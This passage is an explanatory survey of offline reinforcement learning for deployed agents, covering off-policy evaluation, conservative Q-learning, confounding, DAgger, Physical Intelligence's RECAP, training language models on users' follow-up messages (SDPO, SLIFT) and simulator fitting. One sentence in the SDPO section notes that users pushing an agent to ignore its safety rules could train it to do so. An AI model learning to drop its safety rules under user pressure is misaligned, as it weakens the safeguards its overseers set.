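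One alternative is to weight individual steps instead of whole conversations. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) does this by estimating how much more or less often the new policy would reach each situation and take each action there. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show when this can work. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, and the current situation contains everything that matters for what comes next, even one long run can be enough to evaluate a quite different policy. If the rules change from step to step, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the old one. Support conversations fit the first case poorly, because what a customer tried an hour ago may matter but be missing from the agent's summary.

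The other solution is to change the policy less at a time, which favours many small updates over one large one. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that engineers often cannot know in advance how well the data covers an arbitrary policy, but can ensure good coverage by considering only small departures from the old one. Gottesman and colleagues give similar advice and add that a policy should spread its probability over several actions, so that more of the records can be used.

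### How value learning overrates unrecorded actions

So far the new policy has been given, but training has to find one. Many methods do this by learning a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy. A neural network usually computes the Q-values, and it outputs a number for every action, whether or not the records contain it.

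The trouble grows over several steps. In a printer repair, for example, the reward is 1 for solving the problem, and the only action recorded at step five is restarting the print service, which works 60% of the time.

1. The network scores restarting at about 0.6. It also scores reinstalling the driver, which no agent ever tried at this point, and by extrapolation gives it 0.9.
2. To score the actions at step four, training uses the reward received there plus the Q-value of the action that the new policy would take at step five. The policy prefers high scores, so training uses 0.9.
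3. The scores at step four rise towards 0.9, then those at step three, until the whole repair looks better than it is.
4. The policy shifts further towards reinstalling the driver. With no new data, nothing corrects the error.

This can happen even if the network is not optimistic in general. If ten unrecorded actions are each truly worth 0.5 and the network's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten scores will still average about 0.65, because picking the highest score favors actions the network has overestimated. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that during training the network has to score unrecorded actions but never unrecorded situations, because every situation in the calculation comes from the log. Unfamiliar situations become a problem later, when the policy runs.

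Gottesman and colleagues saw a dangerous case of this when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treated such patients aggressively, and many died anyway. The records had almost no cases where doctors withheld treatment, so the training data gave no evidence against the guess that withholding it might work better.

### Conservative Q-learning

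*Pessimism* means scoring poorly recorded actions low, so that training does not favour them on the strength of guesses. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, does this by adding a penalty to ordinary value learning:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of records (x, a, r, x')      # x' is the next situation
    target  ← r + γ · Q(x', a')                # a' chosen by the current policy
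    error   ← ½ · average of (Q(x, a) − target)²
    penalty ← average of  Q(x, ã) − Q(x, a)    # ã chosen by the current policy
    adjust Q to reduce  error + α · penalty
    adjust the policy to favour actions with high Q
```

The penalty lowers the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and raises those of actions in the records. If the current policy chooses as the old one did, the two effects cancel. The error term also keeps the score of an action with many records near the observed results, but it does little to counter the penalty's downward effect on an action with few. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that Kumar and colleagues used for most experiments, a soft maximum over all actions replaces the policy's own choices, so the downward effect is strongest for the action with the highest score.

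When there are few enough situations to keep the scores in a table, minimising this sum has a simple result:

```
Q(x, a) = target − α · (importance weight − 1)
```

In the earlier example, the success rates in the records are 60% for A and 70% for B. Suppose α is 0.01. For a policy that chooses B 80% of the time, B's weight is 16, so its score falls by 15 points to 55%, while A's rises slightly to 60.8%. Training therefore moves the policy back towards A. This shrinks B's weight and raises its score until the two scores meet at 60.5%, when the agent chooses B a little over half the time.

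If the recorded success rates are right, this compromise solves about 65% of problems, compared with 60.5% for the old agent and 70% for one that always chooses B. Pessimism therefore gives up half of the possible gain, but it also halves the loss if the 50 records overstate B's success rate. If B's true rate were only 55%, always choosing B would score almost five percentage points below the old agent, and the compromise would score about two and a half points below it.

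Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value with high probability. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimated value of a single frequently recorded action can still be too high. Their derivation assumes that every action appears at least once in each recorded situation, and they leave a rigorous proof for deep neural networks to later work.

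An experiment on a simulated one-legged hopping robot also checked the bound. The table shows each learned policy's predicted value minus its true value. The comparison methods train several value networks and use the lowest estimate, a common safeguard against overestimation.

| Who made the records | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-skill policy | +26 trillion | +885,000 | −7 |
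| A medium-skill and an expert policy | +3.7 million | +24,050 | −43 |
| A mixture of policies | +15 million | +2,470 | −11 |

Better estimates led to better policies mainly when the data came from several policies. With such data, CQL scored 48.6 on the hopping task, where an expert scores about 100, compared with 25.3 for the best earlier method. With data from a single policy, CQL usually scored about the same as the best alternative. A company that pools the records of successive agents also has data from several policies, but results from a hopping robot may not carry over to a chat service.

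### What pessimism costs

The main drawback is that training passes over good actions because they are rare. The extent depends on α, which has no universal setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range and describes an automatic adjustment meant to stop the scores from becoming "uselessly pessimistic". In the A and B example, where rewards run from 0 to 1, even α = 1 would lower B's initial score by 15 and keep the agent very close to its old behaviour.

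The form of the penalty also matters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, notes that a simpler penalty without the upward push on recorded actions tends to underestimate too much. Kumar and colleagues measured this on the hopping robot, using data from one medium-skill policy. The simpler version's estimate was 157 below the true value, compared with 7 for full CQL. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024), Shimizu, Levine and colleagues separate unrecorded actions that are easy to estimate from those that are hard. For example, a driver setting halfway between two well-tested ones probably needs less caution than a new kind of repair. Their method beat earlier ones on standard robot benchmarks while keeping the scores conservative.

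### What a human operator knew

A company's first dataset often consists of old calls handled by people, and these can be misleading even when every action appears thousands of times. An operator may hear a grinding noise over the phone and decide that the printer needs replacing. If the log holds only the typed notes, the reason for that decision is missing. *Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that hidden confounding can make it impossible to work out a new policy's value from the records.

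*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which actions have no effect, retold here with printer faults. Half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and only the easy ones get solved, whatever the operator does. The operator can hear which kind of fault it is, and at each step continues the script two-thirds of the time if it is easy and one-third of the time if it is hard. After one decision, the records show a 67% success rate for continuing and 33% for stopping. After five, they show 97% for always continuing and 3% for never continuing. The true rate is 50% for both, and collecting more calls makes the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

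The sepsis research shows how hard it is to distinguish confounding from poor coverage. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment. Gottesman and colleagues had pointed to the lack of untreated severe cases, but Liu and colleagues blamed confounding, since sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. Both causes could contribute. Pessimism helps with poor coverage because it lowers the score of choices that doctors hardly ever made. It does little about confounding where the records contain plenty of both treatments, because the penalty there is small and the misleading difference in outcomes remains. Zhao likewise writes that conservative methods "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

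Hidden confounding is easier to rule out for a frozen AI agent than for a person, because the agent's choice depends only on its input and a random draw. If the log captures the whole input, the agent's own decisions have no hidden confounding. Hidden confounding can return if a business rule uses a customer field that the log omits, or if a person edits the agent's reply after a phone call. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems at technology companies often depend on unlogged features. It is therefore worth recording whether the agent, a rule or a person made each decision, and making some decisions with a logged random number.

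With old human records, an analyst can ask how strongly hidden information would have to influence decisions to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues measure this influence by Γ, the most that hidden information can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another. In the printer example, the odds of continuing go from 1:2 to 2:1, so Γ is 4. They tested their method in a sepsis simulator with Γ set to 5, where a hidden factor affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. Their worst-case bounds favoured antibiotics up to a Γ of 5.6, whereas a cruder bound could not rank the two policies beyond 1.75. But the analyst has to choose a plausible Γ from knowledge of how people decide. If hidden information affects every decision, the possible error grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

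Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, try to handle confounding, poor coverage and a changed environment together. They use *instruments*, variables that affect the action and influence the outcome only through that action. For the support team, the shift roster might be an instrument if some operators send replacements more readily than others and customers reach them at random. The method uses instruments and data from several sources to estimate the effects of actions in the new setting, then applies pessimism to the remaining uncertainty. Its guarantees depend on causal assumptions that the records alone cannot confirm.

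### Why one round may not be enough

A company could in principle avoid these problems by collecting one excellent dataset, but this would take far more conversations than collecting data in stages. If the agent chose at random at every step, importance weighting would give an unbiased estimate for any policy. With four actions and ten steps, however, there are about a million possible sequences, so recording each one 100 times would take about 105 million conversations. In a staged approach, the agent could randomise the first three steps, which have 64 possible sequences, keep the best sequence, and then randomise the next three steps. Four rounds of 6,400 conversations would cover all ten steps, provided that the results at each stage show which opening is best.

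This is why Huang and colleagues' lower bounds on the number of deployments grow with the length of the task. In their medical example, patients who see no benefit from one stage of treatment may refuse to continue, leaving too few records of the next stage.

These worst-case bounds assume that rewards and transitions between situations are linear in *d* known features, with unknown coefficients. They also depend on the polynomial limit on rollouts, which rules out the 105-million-conversation approach as tasks get longer.

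Policies that always make the same choice in the same circumstances need on the order of *dH* deployments, because a task of *H* steps can have about *dH* independent directions to explore and each such policy covers only a few of them. Random mixtures of policies cover many directions at once, and Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that uses them and needs only *H* deployments, though it needs more rollouts when some directions are hard to reach. Even if the rules of the task are the same at every step, the bound for mixtures is still roughly the smaller of *d* and *H*, because some situations remain many steps away from the start.

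A second round does not automatically solve the problem either. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies learning over multiple rounds under a different linear assumption. It shows that the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log *d*, where *d* is the number of features, if the total amount of data is to stay polynomial. This matters little in practice, because log log *d* only about triples between ten features and a million, but it means that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every problem of this kind.

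A company may be content to improve on its current agent, which is much easier than finding the best possible one. In *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2024) study how to choose one fixed policy for a single further round of data collection with that goal. Their first approach considered every model of the environment consistent with the existing records and chose the data-collection policy with the best guaranteed improvement. The guarantee was close to zero for every policy, which made the choice arbitrary, because the plausible models usually include one in which the current agent is already the best possible and no new data can help. Their solution is to ignore models that leave little to gain when planning the data collection, and to stay pessimistic when training the final policy.

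## Adding deployment records to training datasets

At the end of a deployment, the company has new rollouts, some of which are failures. Suppose a customer's printer has stopped responding. The agent sensibly asks which lights are blinking, but then tells the customer to reinstall the driver. This does not help, and the customer gives up. In the next training run, the company can train the agent to imitate this conversation, leave it out, or use it to work out which of the two actions was the mistake.

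### What training does with a failed run

*Imitation learning* raises the probability of the actions the agent took in each recorded situation. If it is applied to every conversation, it trains the new agent to behave like the old one, including giving the same bad advice. *Filtered imitation* copies only successful rollouts, giving their actions a weight of 1 and the actions in failed rollouts a weight of 0. *Value-based learning* estimates each action's Q-value and favours actions with high values.

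| Method | Effect of the failed conversation |
|---|---|
| Imitate everything | Both the question and the driver advice become more likely |
| Imitate successes only | None, because the filter removes the whole conversation, including the good question |
| Estimate values | The driver advice loses value, while the question keeps its value if conversations that include it usually end well |

Filtered imitation can improve a policy, but often slowly. If the agent makes one choice per conversation and copies the successes in its latest batch perfectly, then

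```
new probability of an action = old probability × its success rate / overall success rate
```

In the earlier example, the agent started the troubleshooting script in 95% of conversations, with a 60% success rate, and offered a list of likely problems in the other 5%, with a 70% success rate. One round of filtered imitation raises the list's share from 5% to 5.8%. At that pace, the list would take about 19 rounds to reach half of all conversations, and more if the company also keeps training on older records. A value-based method compares the two success rates directly and could switch to the list in one round, though pessimism would make it less likely to switch while the list has only 50 records.

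Filtering for success is also crude in longer tasks, because a successful conversation may contain a bad step from which the agent recovered. A model trained to imitate that conversation learns to copy the bad step along with the rest.

### The Stanford experiments

Dong and colleagues compared the three approaches at Stanford, in work first released in 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. They used six simulated robot tasks, including lifting, stacking and threading. For each task, they chose a number of human demonstrations, at most 100, that would give the first policy a success rate of 30 to 65%. They then ran 10 to 20 rounds of 200 rollouts each.

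Imitating all the data did worst on all six tasks. Filtered imitation improved at first but often levelled off early, and value-based learning usually performed much better. The team's full method performed up to twice as well as earlier methods. Value-based learning also made better use of data. When the team varied the number of rollouts per round, for example from 50 to 200, value-based learning clearly benefited from larger batches on all but one task, while both forms of imitation tended to stop improving.

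The value-based method has three parts:

1. The team trains a policy by imitation on all the rollouts, including failures, so that it can propose the full range of movements in the data.
2. They separately train a network to estimate Q-values from the same rollouts.
3. When the robot runs, the policy proposes 64 actions and the robot takes the one with the highest Q-value.

For the second part, they used *implicit Q-learning*, which avoids scoring actions missing from the records. It estimates a situation's value as an average of the recorded actions' Q-values, weighted towards the higher ones. If two equally common actions have Q-values of 0.2 and 0.8, the plain average is 0.5, but the study's setting gives 0.68.

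How the policy used the Q-values mattered as much as having them. A common alternative, *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), uses them during training to weight each recorded action, and the weight grows exponentially with how much better the action is than average. AWR gave a better first policy on nearly every task, but it failed to improve over the rounds on any of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that a policy trained this way adapts badly when new rollouts change the mix of actions in the data.

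The team also got much better results from a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct movements, than from a simple policy, which represents one average movement and a spread around it. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average movement runs into the obstacle. A simple policy can be enough for online learning, where the policy keeps changing and so keeps trying new actions, but a frozen policy has to start with enough variety to produce useful rollouts.

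The team hypothesizes that a lack of variety also explains why filtered imitation levelled off. On two tasks, they mapped where the robot's hand went during successful rollouts, and the value-based policies covered a much wider area. Filtered imitation copies successes that mostly resemble what the policy already does, so each round adds less that is new. Value-based learning can also use good moves from failed rollouts, so it has more to learn from.

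If too little variety is the bottleneck, adding some deliberately should help. The team added a little random noise to the robot's movements during data collection, correlated over time so that it pushed the arm the same way for several steps instead of cancelling out. The noise raised average performance at every batch size and barely changed how often the rollouts succeeded. It did not make performance grow faster with more data, probably because larger batches already contain the same variety. Some deployments cannot accept even a little noise. A support agent would need a different version, such as sometimes sending its second-choice reply.

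The team also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a roll of tape and hang it on a hook. Starting from five demonstrations, they ran three rounds of 30 rollouts, and the success rate rose by 30%. Filtered imitation did not improve on the first policy. A third method kept the original policy and used a Q-network trained on 90 rollouts to choose among its proposals. It did worst, which suggests that the policy itself has to learn from the new data. The real-world test covers only one task on one robot, and most of the evidence comes from simulation. The study is also limited to continuous movements and policies that already succeed some of the time, and Dong and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to systems that choose from a fixed set of actions.

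### Human corrections

A Q-value can show that the driver advice was poor, but it cannot supply good advice that the agent never tried. A person can supply that advice as a correction. Corrections are especially useful for policies trained on demonstrations because these policies suffer from *compounding errors*. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of its own work, explains the problem. A robot trained by imitation makes a small mistake, such as placing its gripper slightly wrong. Its situation now differs a little from the demonstrations, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, and so on until the task fails.

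If a policy makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. If the policy could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. Real policies fall between these extremes, and practice at recovering moves them towards the lower averages.

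Expert demonstrations contain few recoveries because experts seldom get into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger lets the learner get into trouble and asks an expert what to do there. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop:

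```
for each round t:
    run the mixture  β_t · expert + (1 − β_t) · agent
    record the situations it reaches
    ask the expert for the right action in each of them
    add the answers to all earlier data
    train the next agent to imitate the expert on the whole set
```

In DAgger, the expert chooses the action at each step with probability β_t, and the agent chooses it otherwise. The expert also records the action it would take in the situations the agent reaches, so a failed run provides examples of how to avoid or repair the failure. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a 3D racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both.

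DAgger fits the deployment cycle well because its mixture of expert and learned policies stays fixed during each round of data collection. For a support agent, β, the expert's share of the mixture, can even be zero, since staff can read the logs afterwards and write the reply the agent should have given at each point. But they can correct only that one reply, because they don't know how the customer would have answered it.

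With robots, it is hard to say afterwards exactly how each joint should have moved, so in *human-gated* DAgger a person watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. The recording of the takeover shows how to recover from that mistake.

For a correction to work, the person has to notice the problem in time and handle it well. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's account, adds that taking over disrupts the task and that even expert operators do not correct consistently. Corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

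### RECAP

Physical Intelligence released RECAP, a method that combines learning from corrections with learning from outcomes, in November 2025. It trains a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs robot movements. The starting model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, the team first trains the model on demonstrations of that task, then runs the following steps one or more times.

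The frozen policy collects data by attempting the task many times. Some attempts are fully autonomous, and in others an operator can take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.

Amin and colleagues trained a value function, a separate, smaller network that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. Every step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts a large extra amount, so the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. The network learns from how each recorded attempt ended, never from its own guesses, so it avoids the spiral of rising scores described in the previous section. The drawback is that it measures how well past behaviour usually turned out, which may be well below what is possible. They accepted this because the method was simple and reliable.

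**Label the actions.** The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

```
advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps
          + value 50 steps later
          − value now
```

Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value function predicts that the task will take 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot instead picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150. The bad grip receives this negative advantage even if the visible failure comes later, when the holder does not fit into the machine.

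The team converts these numbers into "positive" and "negative" labels, using a threshold that usually makes about 40% of the new autonomous data positive. The team always labels human corrections positive, assuming that operators correct well.

The policy learns by imitation from all the data, with the label as extra text in its input. When the robot runs, the input always contains the "positive" label. Failed attempts therefore stay in the dataset, where they help the policy learn which actions are negative. The team trains each new policy from the original pre-trained model instead of the previous round's policy to prevent gradual drift.

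By Bayes' rule, asking for positive actions changes the policy as follows:

```
π(a | positive, x) = π(a | x) × P(positive | a, x) / P(positive | x)
```

This has the same form as the formula for filtered imitation, but replaces the condition "the whole run succeeded" with "this action had a positive advantage". A good grip therefore still counts as good if the run later failed, and a clumsy one counts as bad even if the run succeeded.

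The team measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because it reflects both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with the same model after training on task demonstrations but before any practice.

| Task | New attempts | Throughput | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | up 50% | over 90% success after one round |
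| Folding varied laundry | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | more than doubled | failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections, one round | more than doubled | failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600, plus 360 with corrections, per round for two rounds | doubled, after falling in the first round | about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

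The final policies also ran for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

These are large gains from modest amounts of data, but for most tasks the results do not separate the effect of corrections from that of autonomous practice. T-shirt folding gives the clearest evidence of the effect of practice alone, because it used no corrections. Another test aimed to stop the robot from folding shirts with the collar facing down, and the robot ended with a 97% success rate. According to the main text, this improvement came from practice alone, but an appendix lists more than 600 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The paper also describes the 600 box attempts as autonomous in one place and as demonstrations in another.

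Physical Intelligence also used the T-shirt task to compare ways of using the value function. Given the same data, AWR and a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO both fell far short of RECAP. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. It had also done poorly in the Stanford study, on different robots and tasks. The method that worked in each study trains the policy by plain imitation on all the data, good and bad, and uses the value estimate separately. The Stanford method uses it to choose among proposals, and RECAP uses it as an input label.

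RECAP still depends on people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene after each attempt. In later fleet work, Wang and colleagues use human takeovers as well as autonomous rollouts, while *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no further expert actions. That paper also describes earlier work that detected success automatically by predicting the steps remaining, which would remove much of the labelling.

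### Learning from a user's next message

A support agent has no value function to score each word it writes, and most customers never rate a conversation, but customers do often reply. A reply such as "that menu doesn't exist" is a correction that needs no extra labeling, even if it doesn't contain the right answer.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published a way to train on such messages in March 2026. It needs no ratings and no reward model. The method relies on the fact that language models can often improve an answer once they have the user's reaction. It gives the model the original request again, this time with the user's next message added as a hint, and checks how the hint changes the probability of each token in the reply the user had received. For token number *i*, the training signal is

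```
A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)
```

where *x* is the conversation so far, *y* the reply, *y*_<*i* the part of the reply before token *i*, and *o* the user's next message. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive *A* and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

Suppose a customer asks how to clear a paper jam, the agent begins with a long apology, and the customer writes "just the steps, please". The word "sorry" might have a probability of 0.30 without the hint and 0.03 with it. Its signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If the first word of the instructions goes from 0.20 to 0.60, its signal is about +1.1, so training makes it more likely. The next agent then tends to start with the steps without being told.

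The same update can be written as *distillation*, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of another:

```
loss = Σ_i  KL( π(· | x, y_<i)  ‖  π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )
```

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the bar means that the version with the hint stays fixed during each update. The teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher has seen the user's reaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signal for a whole reply equals the user's unstated reward for it minus a normalising term.

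They trained on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies that were followed by another message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, and the dataset did not include the probabilities those models gave to their tokens, an example of the incomplete logging described in the first section. Without these probabilities, the team could not use importance weights and accepted a biased version of the method.

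The table gives scores for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions. The last two columns are ArenaHard-v2, which here covers hard maths and coding requests, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Maths and coding | MMLU-Pro |
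|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| with SDPO | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| imitating the logged replies | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| with SDPO | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| with SDPO on unselected chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

The smaller model's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval is substantial, but most of the other gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an improvement of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. The smaller model's scores in maths and coding also fell somewhat. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, improved by about one point on AlpacaEval.

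Training the model to imitate the logged replies clearly harmed it. Some replies came from older, weaker models, and an earlier analysis had found that users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations. Training on the same conversations with SDPO improved the model, because SDPO could lower the probability of the parts users complained about.

The main results come from conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, about 3% of a larger collection. On a random sample from the whole collection, SDPO still helped a little on AlpacaEval and IFEval but slightly reduced the maths and coding score. SDPO tolerates unselected data partly because unrelated messages produce almost no signal. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27 × 4?", using the second message as a hint hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the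 email.

However, SDPO cannot distinguish good feedback from bad. If users push an agent to ignore its safety rules, SDPO can make the agent more likely to ignore them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding principles to the hint for how the model should interpret feedback.

### Limiting each lesson to the cases it fits

An agent can learn too broad a lesson even from honest feedback. Suppose a customer replies, "That driver is for a different model. I'm on a tablet, so please leave out the screenshots. Also, where is my refund?" The first sentence identifies an error the agent should avoid with every customer. The second is a reasonable request that applies only to some customers, and the third is unrelated to the quality of the answer. SDPO uses the whole message as one hint, so the next version of the agent might leave out screenshots for everyone.

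Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, proposed a solution in August 2026, called SLIFT. A language model splits each message into separate points and sorts them by asking whether a fully correct answer to the original request could do without them:

- **Fix**: every fully correct answer must satisfy this point, such as naming the right driver.
- **Spec**: some fully correct answers satisfy it and others do not, such as leaving out screenshots.
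- **Null**: the point is unrelated, unclear or in conflict with the request, so training ignores it.

In logs of real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. If these labels are roughly right, only about a fifth of what users write after an answer justifies changing the agent's behaviour for everyone.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points by a form of SDPO, with an extra penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The second, the Specialist, learns from the Spec points. It receives the request and the Generalist's draft, and either leaves the draft unchanged or outputs instructions for changing it, which the Generalist uses to revise the draft once. The Specialist gets no feedback from the current user, so it has to infer from the request whether, for example,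 the customer is on a tablet.

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, which scores models on new requests after they have trained on feedback from earlier ones. Their results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4.

| Model | Before training | SDPO | Generalist only | Full SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49.8 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

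Sorting the feedback and keeping the two kinds of lesson separate both helped. Training the larger model's Generalist on both Fix and Spec points, without a Specialist, lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1. The Specialist also needed examples of drafts it should leave alone. Without them, the larger model's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because the Specialist kept changing answers that already followed the instructions. The full system changed fewer than one in five drafts on every test.

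The feedback in MemoryBench comes from a language model simulating the user, which makes learning easier. Li and colleagues judged that 97% of tasks in the simulated logs had fully usable feedback, compared with 50% in the real ones. After training on real conversations, the larger model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. It gained only about one point when WildReward, a reward model trained on users' reactions, compared its answers with the logged replies. Limiting each lesson looks sound, but how much it would help in a real service is less certain.

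SLIFT also depends on the model to sort feedback about its own mistakes. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call the basic difficulty with this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Suppose a customer says that the latest update removed a menu the model recommended. If the model knows nothing about the update, it cannot tell from its existing knowledge whether the customer is mistaken or has told it exactly what it needs to learn.

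The UNO method measures how surprising user feedback is. The model first predicts what a good answer would need without seeing the user's reaction, and a second model compares this prediction with what users asked for across a group of similar conversations. If the difference is small, UNO trains an add-on that answers such requests directly and keeps it only if it passes a test. If the difference is large, UNO trains a critic that suggests changes to the original model's drafts. This limits the damage from false feedback, but someone still has to check whether a user's claim, such as that a menu has gone, is true.

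Most of these language-model results cover a single round of training, but Li and colleagues also tested two rounds. They trained on half of the MemoryBench tasks, used the new model to collect simulated feedback on the other half, and trained again. Every method improved in both rounds, and SLIFT's lead grew in the second.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested repeated rounds of deployment and training on two text games whose rules the model had to discover by playing. After a batch of games, the model wrote down general lessons from its records. The team then trained it to respond the same way without the lessons in its input as it had with them. This is like moving the banking agents' external memory, described earlier, into the model's weights between deployments. Success rates rose over successive rounds, and by the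 third round of one game the model's responses were about 70% of their original length. Written lessons worked much better than raw game records. After every move, the model received an accurate description of what had happened, which customers often do not provide.

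## Correcting physical simulators with deployment records

A company can also use its deployment records to correct the simulator it uses to train the next policy. This matters most for robots and vehicles, because real trials are slow and can cause damage. A policy can attempt a task thousands of times in a simulator, but it may learn to rely on the simulator's errors.

Engineers use deployment records to correct simulators in three ways. *Parameter fitting* keeps the equations of a hand-built simulator and adjusts the numbers in them, such as friction and mass. *Learning a dynamics model* replaces the equations with a neural network that predicts what happens next. *Adding scenes* keeps the physics unchanged and recreates situations from the records, often ones where the policy failed.

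### Fitting friction, mass and other parameters

To fit parameters, engineers replay the recorded commands in the simulator and measure how far the simulated motion strays from the real motion. They then search for the parameter values θ that make this gap smallest. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, did this for a powered wheelchair by minimising

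```
J(θ) = Σ over manoeuvres  √( average over time of ‖p_sim(t, θ) − p_real(t)‖² )
```

where *p* is the position of the middle of the rear axle. Each term is the typical distance, in metres, between the simulated and the real wheelchair. A search program tried 500 settings of 13 parameters, using recordings of a straight run, a turn, a circle and an S-curve. On a figure-eight that the search had not used, the typical error fell from 85 cm to 11 cm.

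This is a large improvement, although a figure-eight consists of turns much like those in the other recordings. The fitted values are also not measurements of the wheelchair. For example, the search returned separate values for the drag coefficient and the frontal area, but air resistance depends on their product, so the recordings can at best determine that product. Amano and Azumi therefore treat the fitted values as corrections to the simulator, not as physical constants.

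That ambiguity is harmless for air resistance, because every manoeuvre depends on the same product. With friction it can matter. Suppose a robot's records contain only slow, steady pushes of a box across a table, each needing a force of 1.96 newtons. The force equals friction × mass × gravity, so these two simulators fit the records equally well:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.2 | 0.4 |
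| Mass of the box | 1.0 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Force for a steady push | 1.96 N | 1.96 N |
| Sliding distance after release at 1 m/s | 25 cm | 13 cm |

Now a new policy shoves the box and lets go. The sliding distance is speed² / (2 × friction × gravity), which depends on friction but not on mass, so the simulators disagree. If the table edge is 20 cm away, the box falls off in A but stays on in B. Even a million more slow pushes would not show which simulator is right. Fixed-policy deployment makes this problem likely, because a frozen policy keeps repeating the same kinds of movement.

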